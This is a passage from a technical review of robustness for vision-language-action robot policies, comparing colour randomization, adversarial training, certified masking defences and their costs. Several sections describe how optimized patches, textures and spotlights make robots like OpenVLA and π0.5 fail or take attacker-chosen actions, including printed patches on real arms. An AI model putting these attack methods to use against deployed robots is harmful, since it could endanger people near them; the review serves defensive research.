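Watanabe and colleagues then tested both models on the same camera images in grey. The ordinary model succeeded in 0% of attempts on Spatial and Long and 10% on Object. The model trained on random colours did as well in grey as in colour, succeeding in 80.1% of attempts in grey and 79.4% in colour on Spatial, and 90.5% in grey and 89.8% in colour on Object.

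Random colours are supposed to have this effect when colour doesn't matter. The LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to use colour to tell apart two objects of the same shape, so the benchmark can't reveal the damage.

However, the grey test isn't proof on its own, because some training images had a saturation factor near 0 and were almost grey. A model could learn to handle these and still use colour when it is present. Better evidence comes from a test on a real robot arm, in which Watanabe and colleagues placed a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape on the table and told the robot which one to pick up. They compared three ways of training. The third, which they call ChromaGuard, randomizes saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness as before but never changes the hue.

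Each percentage in the table comes from 80 attempts. The last column shows how often the robot chose the right ball, counting only attempts in ordinary light that ended in success or with the wrong ball.

| Model | Training images | Ordinary light | Spotlight | Right ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Unaltered | 78.8% | 21.3% | 97% |
| SmolVLA | Random colours | 48.8% | 37.5% | 51% |
| SmolVLA | Random, hue fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% | 100% |
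| π0.5 | Unaltered | 47.5% | 18.8% | 52% |
| π0.5 | Random colours | 40.0% | 47.5% | 46% |
| π0.5 | Random, hue fixed | 51.3% | 55.0% | 51% |

After training on random colours, SmolVLA chose the right ball about as often as a coin toss would. It could still reach and grasp, and nearly all of its failures were grasps of the wrong ball. With the hue fixed, it almost always chose correctly, even under the spotlight. (The paper's abstract gives 97.5% and 92.5% for this version, which would fit a smaller set of 40 attempts.)

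In a second task the robot only had to put a single red ball into a bin, so colour hardly mattered. Under the spotlight, each of the two kinds of random training raised SmolVLA from 0% to 67.5% and π0.5 from 25.0% to 77.5%.

The π0.5 results in the colour task don't support the method in the same way, because the ordinary version of π0.5 already chose between red and blue at random. It had no colour perception for the augmentation to destroy or for ChromaGuard to preserve. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's earlier training caused this. The 95% intervals extend about 11 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish π0.5's three clean results. Under the spotlight, both kinds of random training clearly beat no augmentation, but the difference between the two, 47.5% against 55.0%, could be chance.

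Watanabe and colleagues describe ChromaGuard as adversarial training, with the goal of finding weights that minimize the worst loss over colour settings. In practice, they draw the settings uniformly at random instead of searching for the worst one. They report that it takes no more computation than ordinary augmentation, whereas an inner search of several steps would take more. ChromaGuard is therefore domain randomization with one parameter held fixed. They didn't train a version on searched lights, so the study can't show whether a search would have done better.

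The width of the randomization ranges also mattered. When Watanabe and colleagues narrowed the saturation and brightness ranges to their software's default settings, success under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 45.0%. Fixing the brightness as well as the hue reduced it to 60.0%, and fixing the sharpness reduced it to 62.5%, which is odd because a spotlight has little to do with sharpness. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each variant had only 40 attempts and one reported model.

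Fixing the hue also doesn't protect every colour distinction. Red and pink have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which ChromaGuard still varies. When the robot had to choose between a red and a pink ball, it succeeded in 82.5% of attempts in ordinary light and 72.5% under the spotlight. In all 11 failures under the spotlight, it grasped the wrong ball. An attacker searching for a new light to use against this model would probably do well to start with similar colours like these. Watanabe and colleagues say they haven't explored attacks that adapt to the robot.

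### Which changes should leave the action alone

A factor such as colour can be safe to randomize in one part of an image but determine the correct action in another. Qi and Yang (2026) built a simulated kitchen task in *RoboMP-DINOv2* in which a green stove light means "take the pot off the stove" and a red one means "put the butter in the pot". A policy trained with random colours over the whole image succeeded in 25% of attempts with the green light and 19% with the red. A policy trained with random colours only on selected objects, not including the stove light, succeeded in 88% with the green light and 71% with the red.

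The second policy also had a different image encoder, so the colours explain only part of that gap. In another test, Qi and Yang kept the policy the same and moved the random colours from the whole image to the task objects. In cluttered scenes with objects in unfamiliar colours, success rates stayed low but rose in all three tasks, from 0% to 14% at stacking cubes with two arms, from 2% to 8% at placing a cube and from 0% to 34% at pulling a tool.

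Recolouring only some objects requires knowing which pixels belong to them. A simulator has this information. For real recordings, a segmentation model would have to find the objects, and its mistakes would put random colours on regions that should not change.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, put the distinction into the training goal. For each image $o$ in a simulated pick-and-place task, their program makes two altered versions. In the task-preserving version $o_{\text{same}}$, the robot, the target object and the plate stay where they are, but the background changes and the stray objects disappear. In the task-altering version $o_{\text{diff}}$, the target object has moved or turned, so the robot may need a different grasp. The training loss is

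$$L_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o_{\text{same}})\big)-\beta\min\Big(c,\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o_{\text{diff}})\big)\Big)$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the model's distribution over actions for image $o$. The second term pushes the model toward the same actions for $o$ and $o_{\text{same}}$, much as Slaoui and colleagues' penalty pushed an agent toward the same internal description of recoloured images. The third term pushes the actions for $o$ and $o_{\text{diff}}$ apart, up to the limit $c$. Without this limit, training could lower the loss endlessly by pushing them further apart.

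Each number in the results table is π0.5's success rate in scenes unlike those in training. The comparison model also trained on randomly chosen tables and stray objects, so the gains are in addition to those from random variation.

| Training | New table | New lighting | New object pose | More clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation only | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
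| Plus "same action" term | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| Plus "different action" term | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| Plus both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 62.9% |

The "same action" term accounts for most of the gain. It even helped with lighting, which never varied in training. The "different action" term had little effect on its own and slightly lowered success on new poses, probably because it only encourages the actions to differ, whether or not the new action is correct. On OpenVLA, both terms together raised the average from 77.9% to 87.0%.

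The result for camera viewpoints was similar. Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 with the camera turned by up to 20 degrees and used a view from another camera angle as the task-preserving image. Within that range, success was about 70% with or without the extra terms. At 28 degrees, outside the training range, the extra terms raised success from 20.6% to 32.9%.

This method could in principle keep a robot from learning to ignore colour. An image with the red and blue balls swapped would be a task-altering view, and a model that ignored colour would have a higher loss because it would choose the same actions for the original and swapped images. However, this remains a guess, because Peng and colleagues altered only the object's pose and tested the method only in simulation.

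### Training on every disturbance at once

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, object to RobustVLA's practice of training on clean and disturbed inputs together. They argue that the model must respond to small details in clean images but ignore them in noisy ones, so when both appear in the same stage of training, the updates for one can work against the updates for the other.

Their own method trains the model on disturbed and clean data in separate stages. In the first stage, the disturbances grow more severe, first in the instructions and then in the images. For a blocked camera, severity is the share of the picture that the obstacle covers. The program draws disturbances from preset families within the current severity limit instead of searching for the worst one. In the second stage, the model trains only on clean data to regain precision.

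Xie and colleagues compared this with joint training on the same disturbances, using OpenVLA. "Unseen" disturbances are types that neither method met in training.

| Training | Instructions, seen | Instructions, unseen | Images, seen | Images, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| First stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Joint training | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
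| Both stages | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

Separating the stages helped somewhat with instructions but made no measurable difference for seen image disturbances. For unseen ones, the staged model only matched the original. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to unseen visual disturbances is still limited.

Their measurements of the conflict support the same conclusion. They computed the cosine between the gradient from clean inputs and the gradient from disturbed ones, which is 0 when the two updates are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. For the original OpenVLA, it was 0.09 for disturbed instructions and 0.51 for disturbed images. The clean and disturbed updates therefore agreed fairly well for images and were nearly unrelated, not opposed, for instructions. The objection seems stronger for language than for vision.

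Their results do, however, cast doubt on the weak showing of random training in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on π0:

| Disturbance | π0 | RobustVLA | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed colours | 61.7% | 69.5% | 93.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Rotation | 73.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Image shift | 74.6% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

STRONG-VLA matched RobustVLA on rotation and image shift, the two disturbances where the bandit had helped most, without searching for harmful noise. A better schedule for random disturbances may therefore achieve much of what the bandit did. However, Xie and colleagues probably copied the figures for π0 and RobustVLA from Guo and colleagues instead of running the models again, since the figures match to the decimal. Small differences in set-up could therefore affect the comparison.

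RobustVLA outperforms STRONG-VLA under Gaussian noise, with success rates of 60.9% and 1.0% on OpenVLA. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training.

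## Whether random variation protects against targeted patches

Random colour changes protected SmolVLA against a spotlight that Watanabe and colleagues had found by search. An adversarial patch is a harder test because random draws cover the spotlight's six parameters far better than the 7,500 colour values in a 50-by-50 patch.

### Six numbers and 7,500 numbers

Suppose a model's output depends linearly on the patch. Every colour value has a weight of the same size $w$, some positive and some negative, and can move up or down by $c$ from mid-grey. As with the linear detector that took 150,000 colour values, the effects add up if an attacker moves every value in the harmful direction and mostly cancel if the directions are random. The typical random total grows only with the square root of the number of values. For $d$ values, the ratio between the worst change and a typical random one is

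$$\frac{d\,w\,c}{\sqrt{d}\,w\,c}=\sqrt{d}$$

For $d=7{,}500$, the ratio is about 87. The table uses the same linear model to compare a patch with a scene change that has only six adjustable parameters.

| | 6 numbers | 7,500 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst change divided by a typical random one | 2.4 | 87 |
| Chance that one random draw is the worst | 1 in 64 | about 1 in 10^2258 |
| Most harmful of 1,000 random draws, as a share of the worst | 100% | about 4% |

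More draws hardly help. The most harmful of a million random patches would still reach less than 6% of the worst case.

The cancellation also weakens training. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the worst patch shifts the output by 10 units, a squared error of 100. Random patches then add only $100/7{,}500$, or about 0.013, to the average loss, so training barely changes the weights. With six numbers instead of 7,500, random draws would add about 17, and training would reduce the weights quickly.

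The ratio can be lower than 87 for a real robot policy. It is 87 only if all the weights are the same size. In general it is $\sum|w_i|/\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which is close to 1 if a few pixels dominate. Printing and photographing a patch also blurs it. If the camera can resolve only blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, the patch has 300 independent values instead of 7,500, and the ratio drops to about 17.

Networks aren't linear. A random patch can hide the bowl or look unfamiliar, and these effects don't cancel out. The failure rate can't exceed 100%, however strong the patch is. A network might also learn to ignore odd patches in general. So the argument gives a reason to expect a gap between random and optimized patches, but experiments are needed to measure it.

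### Noise patches and optimized patches on OpenVLA

Xu and colleagues tested their encoder-only attack on OpenVLA in 1,500 attempts per LIBERO suite. OpenVLA failed 25% of attempts with no patch, 47% with a patch of random noise and 100% with the optimized patch.

With a noise patch in the corner of the image, the model's attention from the instruction's words stayed mostly on the arm and the objects, as in the clean image, but with the optimized patch it moved to the patch. This fits the idea that a random patch does harm mainly by covering or cluttering part of the view, while an optimized patch also controls how the model processes the rest.

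The attacker didn't need the exact task or model. A patch optimized on Spatial tasks also made OpenVLA fail every attempt in the other three suites. A patch optimized on the base model made the versions fine-tuned for LIBERO fail 75% of attempts on average.

### Fine-tuning the image encoder on optimized patches

As a defence, Xu and colleagues retrained only the image encoder. Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $x$ a clean image and $x_\delta$ the same image with a patch. The objective is

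$$\min_E\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\alpha\,\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(x_\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term keeps the new encoder's output on clean images close to the original encoder's output. The second pulls its output on a patched image toward the original encoder's output on the same image without the patch. Both terms have equal weight ($\alpha=0.5$). Because the new encoder produces nearly the same vectors as the original, it works in OpenVLA without retraining the language model.

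Each training patch starts as random noise. The attack makes it a little more harmful at each step, and the encoder trains on each intermediate version. After 1,000 steps the program starts again from fresh noise so that the encoder doesn't adapt to one particular patch. The encoder therefore sees nearly random patches just after each restart and strong ones later.

The table shows failure rates averaged over the four suites. The last two rows are for attacks from the 2024 paper by Wang, Han and colleagues, which were not used in fine-tuning.

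| Patch in view | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| Patch that distorts the encoder's output (Xu and colleagues) | 100% | 66% |
| Patch that pushes the motor values away from the correct ones | 97% | 78% |
| Patch that turns the arm's movement in the wrong direction | 97% | 61% |

After fine-tuning, a noise patch did no measurable harm, but optimized patches still caused failures in 61% to 78% of attempts. Tests with only random patches would have missed this weakness, so resistance to random patches is poor evidence of resistance to targeted ones.

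Fine-tuning gave uneven protection against optimized patches. Under Xu and colleagues' own attack, the fine-tuned model failed 39% of Spatial attempts and 91% of Long attempts, up 22 and 42 points from the rates without a patch. The patch that pushes the motor values away did more damage than the one the encoder had trained on, and the model still failed 97% of Long attempts under it.

Xu and colleagues do not say whether they reused the old patches against the new encoder. If they did, 78% is only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, because the attacker could always use the old patches and could probably do better by optimizing new ones. New patches matter here because the training search was light, with one patch shared by all images and a single update per step. One of Rao and colleagues' patch-trained classifiers looked stable at 100 search steps but failed badly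 at 1,000.

Xu and colleagues showed that training on optimized patches protects against random ones, but they didn't test the reverse, which matters most for domain randomization. That test would train a second copy of the encoder on random patches alone and then optimize new patches against it. None of the other VLA experiments in this section included it either. The closest evidence comes from Rao and colleagues' image classifiers, which still had 99.9% error under attack on CIFAR-10 after training on random patches. A policy with a pretrained encoder and a feedback loop might do better, but the linear argument and the classifier results both suggest that training on random patches wouldn't help it much.

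### Random controls in newer attacks

Several newer attack papers also include a random or ordinary control. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use a pretrained image generator to alter an ordinary picture until the robot takes an action the attacker has chosen, such as staying still. The altered picture still looks natural. Their control is the original picture.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the surface colours of an object the robot handles, instead of adding a patch. The attack searches for a texture that makes the robot's actions differ as much as possible from its normal ones, over the whole task and from several viewpoints. The control is random noise on the same surface.

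The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use two cameras, and Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each view.

| Study and model | Control | Nothing added | Control added | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | Ordinary picture | 23.5% | 39.5% | 100% |
| Han and colleagues, π0-FAST | Ordinary picture | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% |
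| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Noise patch | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, π0 | Noise patch | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| Pang and colleagues, UniVLA | Noise patch | 6.9% | 32.5% | 54.1% |
| Pang and colleagues, π0.5 | Noise patch | 3.4% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, OpenVLA | Noise texture | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, π0.5 | Noise texture | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

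In every row, the controls did some harm and the optimized version did more, but the gap depended on what the attacker knew. The two rows for π0.5 show this best. Pang and colleagues optimized their patches only on PaliGemma, the public vision-language model from which π0.5 was built, and those patches did barely more harm than noise. They explain that training changed most of π0.5's inherited weights, and that the model refines each action over several steps, which could smooth out a disturbance in the image.

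Chen and colleagues' result casts doubt on the second reason. They optimized textures with access to π0.5 itself, and the failure rate rose to 69%, compared with 7% for noise on the same objects. The step-by-step refinement didn't smooth that disturbance away. The texture and patch tests differ in other respects, since a texture sits on the object the robot has to grasp and a patch can be anywhere. Still, a model that resists random patches and patches borrowed from a related model can remain easy to defeat with a direct attack.

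Plain recolouring, which domain randomization usually covers, did little harm in Chen and colleagues' tests. Making the object green, red, yellow or blue raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 24% to between 27% and 30%.

Han and colleagues also checked whether their patch steered the robot or merely confused it. Without a patch, OpenVLA's actions matched the attacker's chosen action 25% of the time, since a robot sometimes stays still anyway. With the patch, they matched 82% of the time when the attacker had the model's gradients and 67% when the attacker could see only its actions. Noise would be very unlikely to produce the chosen action that often, although the study compared these rates with having no patch, not with the unaltered picture.

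Lu and colleagues optimized a patch on one OpenVLA model and tested it on an OpenVLA-OFT model they had not used. Success fell from 98% to 6%, but their main results include no random patch as a control. Their comparison with six older attacks gives a rough substitute. All the patches were placed to avoid covering objects, and the weakest older attack left success at 69%. If a random patch in those places does no more harm than that, the mere presence of a patch accounts for at most 29 of the 92 percentage points lost.

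### Printed patches in front of a real arm

A printed patch must still work after the printer's colours, the room's light and the camera change how it looks. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues placed a printed patch facing an overhead camera while OpenVLA controlled the robot arm. They had optimized the patch to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

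| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move the toy tiger from the red bowl to the grey bowl | 58% | 8% |

The drops from 36 successes to 6 and from 29 to 4 are far too large to be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues did not test a printed random patch, so part of the damage may come from having an unfamiliar 18-centimetre board in the scene. In Xu and colleagues' OpenVLA tests, a noise patch lowered success by at most 27 points, on the Object suite. A 27-point drop on the bottle task would leave 45% success, well above the 12% observed. The optimization therefore probably accounts for much of the drop, though a real board might disturb a real robot more than a pasted square disturbs a simulated one.

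Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they held the patch in the camera's view, carried on when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back. They report no success rates for the real arm, but the repeated stopping and starting makes it unlikely that the arm stopped by coincidence.

Chen and colleagues 3D-printed their altered objects and ran each task 100 times with another Franka arm. The robot failed in about 67% of attempts, compared with 41% to 51% for a flat patch. A flat patch's effect depends more on the camera's angle, whereas a texture stays on the object as it turns.

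### Random pushes and learned pushes on a walking robot

The patch studies don't compare random and targeted disturbances within the same limits, but experiments on legged robots do, though for balance instead of vision. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot in simulation while pushing it at random with forces of up to 100 newtons. They then trained a second network to choose pushes within the same limit, based on the robot's state, and these still made it fall. The robot withstood stronger pushes than one trained without any, so the random training had helped, but it hadn't covered the worst sequences of pushes within that limit.

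A single push is described by two numbers, its forward and sideways strength, but the harm comes from the sequence of pushes, which has many more dimensions. At five changes a second, a ten-second sequence has 100 numbers. The learned adversary also reacts to the robot, pushing when a leg is in the wrong place, which random pushes do only by chance.

Random testing also missed the weakness. In a simpler set-up, where the robot was trained without random pushes, four kinds of standard push test never made it fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made it fall every time. Shi and colleagues gave 100 people with a background in robotics five minutes each to try to make it fall with a joystick, and three succeeded.

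Shi and colleagues then retrained the robot and attacked it afresh, which Xu and colleagues don't report doing. After training against pushes from one side only, the robot fell to a new adversary that could push from both sides and mostly used the other one. A better result came from the controller of a robot that had competed in an underground robotics challenge. Shi and colleagues mixed learned attacks into 5% of its training and kept random disturbances for the rest. Before this, errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's sense of its own tilt, combined with misleading steering commands, were enough to unbalance the real robot. Afterwards, a newly trained adversary failed even with errors of up to 5 degrees.

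### Random noise that comes with a guarantee

Adding noise once to each camera image before it reaches the robot's policy does almost nothing against these attacks. Han and colleagues' patch still caused 98% to 100% failure under added noise, and Chen and colleagues' textures still caused about 87% failure under noise, blurring or compression. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, instead runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common output. Unlike training on random patches, this gives a mathematical guarantee.

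Take an image classifier and noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, added independently to every colour value. Suppose the label "bowl" wins with probability $p$ over the noise. The guarantee is that no change to the image can alter the winning label if its size is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33.

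The reason is that the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. If someone shifts the image by a small amount compared with $\sigma$, most noisy copies of the new image could equally have come from the old one, so the vote can't change much. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary lies straight across the direction of the shift. For a shift of size $r$, the winning probability then falls to

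$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

The winning probability stays above one half as long as the size of the shift, $r$, is less than the radius $R$. With $\sigma=0.5$, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.33=1.16$. A shift of size 1 lowers the winning probability to about 63%, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%.

The guarantee holds for every change within the radius, including optimized ones. But the radius is small. If a patch changes each of its 7,500 values by 0.3, which is moderate for a sticker, the size of the change is

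$$\sqrt{7{,}500\times0.3^2}\approx26$$

This is 22 times the radius. More noise doesn't solve the problem, because a radius of 26 at the same winning probability would need $\sigma$ to be about 11, which would destroy an image with values between 0 and 1. More samples don't solve it either. Even if 100,000 noisy copies with $\sigma=0.5$ were all classified as "bowl", the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p$ would be 0.99993, which gives a radius of only about 1.9.

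Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on a 224-by-224 colour image has a total size of about 194, yet it protects against chosen changes only up to size 1.16. The image has so many dimensions that almost none of the noise's length points in any one direction. Smoothing therefore suits faint changes spread over the whole image, whose total size is small, but not patches, which change a few pixels a lot. Smoothing also takes a vote over labels, whereas a robot's actions are continuous numbers.

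### What CertVLA guarantees instead

A patch is large in colour but small in area, and a certificate can use that. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, cover parts of the camera image with blank squares and check whether the robot's action stays the same. (Hui Lu also led the transferable-patch study in which success fell from 98% to 6%.)

The masks form a grid and overlap enough that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. If each mask is $M$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, the grid can hide any patch up to $M-s+1$ pixels wide. For example, with 75-pixel masks starting at most 26 pixels apart, 49 masks are enough to hide any 50-pixel patch in a 224-by-224 image.

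At each decision the program does the following:

1. It hides the area under one mask, $i$, and records the action $A_i$ that the policy would take.
2. It adds each other mask $j$ in turn and records the action $A_{ij}$.
3. If every $A_{ij}$ is close to $A_i$, the robot carries out $A_i$, and the program marks the decision as certified.
4. Otherwise the program moves on to the next mask. If none passes, the robot takes the action that looked most consistent, without a certificate.

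Suppose mask 3 covers the patch, but the program starts with mask 1, so the patch is still visible when the policy computes $A_1$. If the patch has greatly altered $A_1$, adding mask 3 hides the patch and changes the action, so mask 1 fails the check. If mask 1 passes, $A_1$ must be close to the action that the policy chooses with the patch hidden. The check works without information about which mask covers the patch, what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it.

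"Close" has to mean something definite, because masking changes the action slightly even when there is no attack. Lu and colleagues ran the policy without attacks and recorded how much the action usually changes for each pair of masks. The check passes if

$$d(A_{ij},A_i)\le\tau\,(Q_{ij}+\epsilon)\quad\text{for every }j$$

$d$ is the average difference between two actions, with each movement value scaled by its range. $Q_{ij}$ is the 95th percentile of that difference for masks $i$ and $j$ in unattacked runs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero elsewhere in the method. The multiplier $\tau$ comes from a second set of unattacked runs and is set so that a new unattacked attempt has at least a 50% chance of passing at every decision.

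The table shows success rates in simulation under two kinds of attack, for patches and for object textures like those of Chen and colleagues. The "certified" rate includes only successful attempts in which every decision passed the check.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94% | 82.5% | 70% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 77% |
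| π0 | 83.5% | 62% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These rates are far higher than undefended models reach under similar attacks, but the certificate covers only the attempts that pass, and it guarantees only that the actions stay within a tolerance of the masked predictions. Certified actions are sure to complete the task only if staying within that tolerance is always good enough, which nobody can verify for all situations. A robot arm is sensitive to small errors that repeat in the same direction, and an attacker could try to cause them by pushing every action to the same edge of the tolerance.

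Lu and colleagues also measured the certified rates only under the attacks they tried, so other patches could lower them. When the mask that hides the patch also hides the bowl, the robot may act differently with each additional mask, and the check can fail. An attacker who places the patch with this in mind could cause more uncertified decisions than the tests did, and those decisions have no guarantee.

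The masking method needs a policy that still works when parts of the image are missing, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Lu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned OpenVLA to handle doubly masked images, a step that resembles domain randomization with blank squares. Because the masks remove the optimized patch, the fine-tuning only has to keep the robot competent when part of its view is covered. This is ordinary variation that can be described by a few numbers for the position of the masks.

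On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 pick-and-place attempts without a patch and 4 of 10 with a printed one. With CertVLA it succeeded in 6, and 3 of those successes had a certificate at every decision. With so few attempts, the difference between 4 and 6 successes could be due to chance.

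## What each method costs in data, compute and ordinary performance

Domain randomization takes little extra computation, since it only alters each picture before the model trains on it. Most of the effort goes into choosing the ranges of variation beforehand. Adversarial training takes far more computation because it runs the model several times to find each harmful change. Adversarial domain randomization needs a simulator and many robot attempts.

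| Cost | Domain randomization | Adversarial domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Existing recordings, or new ones from a simulator | New successful attempts, if the hard scenes require different movements | Existing recordings |
| Rendered images | None for pixel edits, often thousands from a simulator | Sometimes fewer than with random draws | None |
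| Simulated attempts for the search | None | Hundreds or more per search | None |
| Forward and backward passes per training step | 1 | 1 | $K+1$, for $K$ search steps |
| Human work | Ranges, and which factors to leave alone | Ranges without impossible scenes, and a score for failure | Kind and size of the allowed changes |

Choosing the settings involves a lot of trial and error. Watanabe and colleagues started from their software's default colour ranges and widened them as far as they could without turning pictures completely white or black. For *RobustVLA*, Guo and colleagues compared three limits on the noise that PGD adds to the recorded actions, which takes a separate training run for each limit. Raising the limit from 0.015 to 0.06 lowered clean success from 95.8% to 93.9%, while success under action disturbances barely changed (51.8% and 53.2%).

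### How search steps multiply training time

An ordinary training step makes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and each step of the inner search adds another of each. If ordinary training takes time $T$ and the search makes $K$ steps before each weight update, adversarial training takes about

$$T_{\text{adv}}\approx(K+1)\,T$$

Watanabe and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 without any such search for 100,000 steps, which took about 42 hours on one graphics processor. With $K=10$, the same run would take about $11\times42=462$ hours, or 19 days. All the figures in the table, including this one, are estimates from the formula, except the two in the first row.

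| Search steps $K$ | π0.5, 100,000 training steps | SmolVLA, 200,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 42 hours | 114 hours |
| 1 | 84 hours | 228 hours |
| 3 | 168 hours | 456 hours |
| 10 | 462 hours | 1,254 hours |

The formula probably underestimates the training time for SmolVLA. Watanabe and colleagues froze its image encoder, so ordinary training can skip the backward pass through the encoder, but a search over pixels needs that pass to compute the gradient at the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forward pass takes 1 unit of time, a full backward pass 2 units, and the shortened backward pass half a unit. An ordinary step then takes 1.5 units and a search step 3. Ten search steps and an update take 31.5 units, which is 21 times as long as an ordinary step, not the 11 times the formula gives.

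Guo and colleagues used three search steps on the image and three on the action. Counting the clean loss and the final pass on each disturbed input, their method makes up to nine passes where ordinary training makes one. The action steps could take less compute, since the image doesn't change between them and the program can reuse its features, so the method probably needs between five and nine times the compute of ordinary training. They report 30,000 training steps with 32 examples each, but no training hours. They recommend more PGD steps for stronger training, and note that these take more memory and time.

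Watanabe and colleagues draw their colour settings at random because, they say, exact worst-case training is computationally prohibitive for VLAs. Nineteen days per model would be hard for a small laboratory with one processor to manage. But their colour changes have only four adjustable properties, and a search over four numbers doesn't need PGD. The program could draw ten settings for each image, run the model forward on each, and train on the one with the highest loss. If a forward pass takes a third of a training step, the π0.5 run would take roughly 180 hours. This would be a real search, though it would find the worst of ten draws rather than the true worst case.

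### What the cheaper searches leave out

Random colour changes added no measurable time. Training SmolVLA took about 114 hours with or without them.

The search for a harmful spotlight took about 4 to 8 hours on the Spatial suite, 4 to 11 on Object and 13 to 14 on Long, which allows the longest attempts. To save time, each trial used only five of the suite's ten tasks. Trials alternated between the two halves so that the search wouldn't tune the spotlight to just a few tasks.

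One search therefore takes little time compared with 114 hours of training, but adversarial domain randomization has to repeat the search as the model improves. Ten searches would take about 40 to 140 hours per suite, so on the longest tasks they could more than double the total time.

Based on these timings, an adaptive attack (a new spotlight search against the retrained SmolVLA) would have taken 4 to 14 hours per suite, a small addition to the several days already used to train each model.

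Liu and colleagues ran their scene searches on a single graphics processor. They varied only two to four parameters, so 500 settings over 50 rounds were enough. When they rotated objects in the Spatial tasks, π0.5's failure rate rose from 18% before the search to 93% after 40 rounds and 98% after all 50. Stopping at 40 rounds would have used a fifth fewer attempts and found nearly the same failure rate.

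The encoder-only patch training of Xu and colleagues takes little compute. It runs one search step per weight update, which at most doubles the training time, and it never runs OpenVLA's much larger language model. Each search step also continues from the previous update's patch instead of starting over. Training lasted up to 50,000 updates with 16 images each.

Each saving makes the training less demanding. A patch shared by all images can't be tailored to the weak points of any one image, and training the encoder alone doesn't test whether the robot's actions are correct. The restarts probably limit the training patches most, because they left each patch only 1,000 search steps, compared with up to 50,000 in Xu and colleagues' attack. This difference may partly explain why OpenVLA still failed most attempts under attack.

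### Costs while the robot is running

A model trained to be robust doesn't run any slower. Guo and colleagues measured about 11 seconds of computation per attempt for their retrained π0, about the same as for the original. BYOVLA, which uses other AI models to find and repaint irrelevant parts of the camera image, took about 50 times as long, or roughly nine minutes per attempt.

CertVLA also requires extra compute at run time. With 49 masks, it needs at least 49 predictions for a certified decision (one with a single mask and 48 with a second mask added). If every mask fails the check, it needs 1,225 predictions.

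*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by finding image regions that attract unusual attention inside the policy and editing them out. Under patch attacks, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 70% on the Object suite. Average success over all four suites was 38% to 55%, depending on the attack. The decision at each control step takes about 549 milliseconds, so a 220-step attempt would take about two minutes.

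### Fewer demonstrations on a real arm

Guo and colleagues also tested whether robust training can replace demonstrations, using a real arm that had to pick up a blue bowl from a blue plate. They fine-tuned π0 and their own method on 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations. Without disturbances, every version succeeded in all attempts. The table shows success under disturbance.

| Demonstrations | π0 | Robustly trained π0 |
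|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
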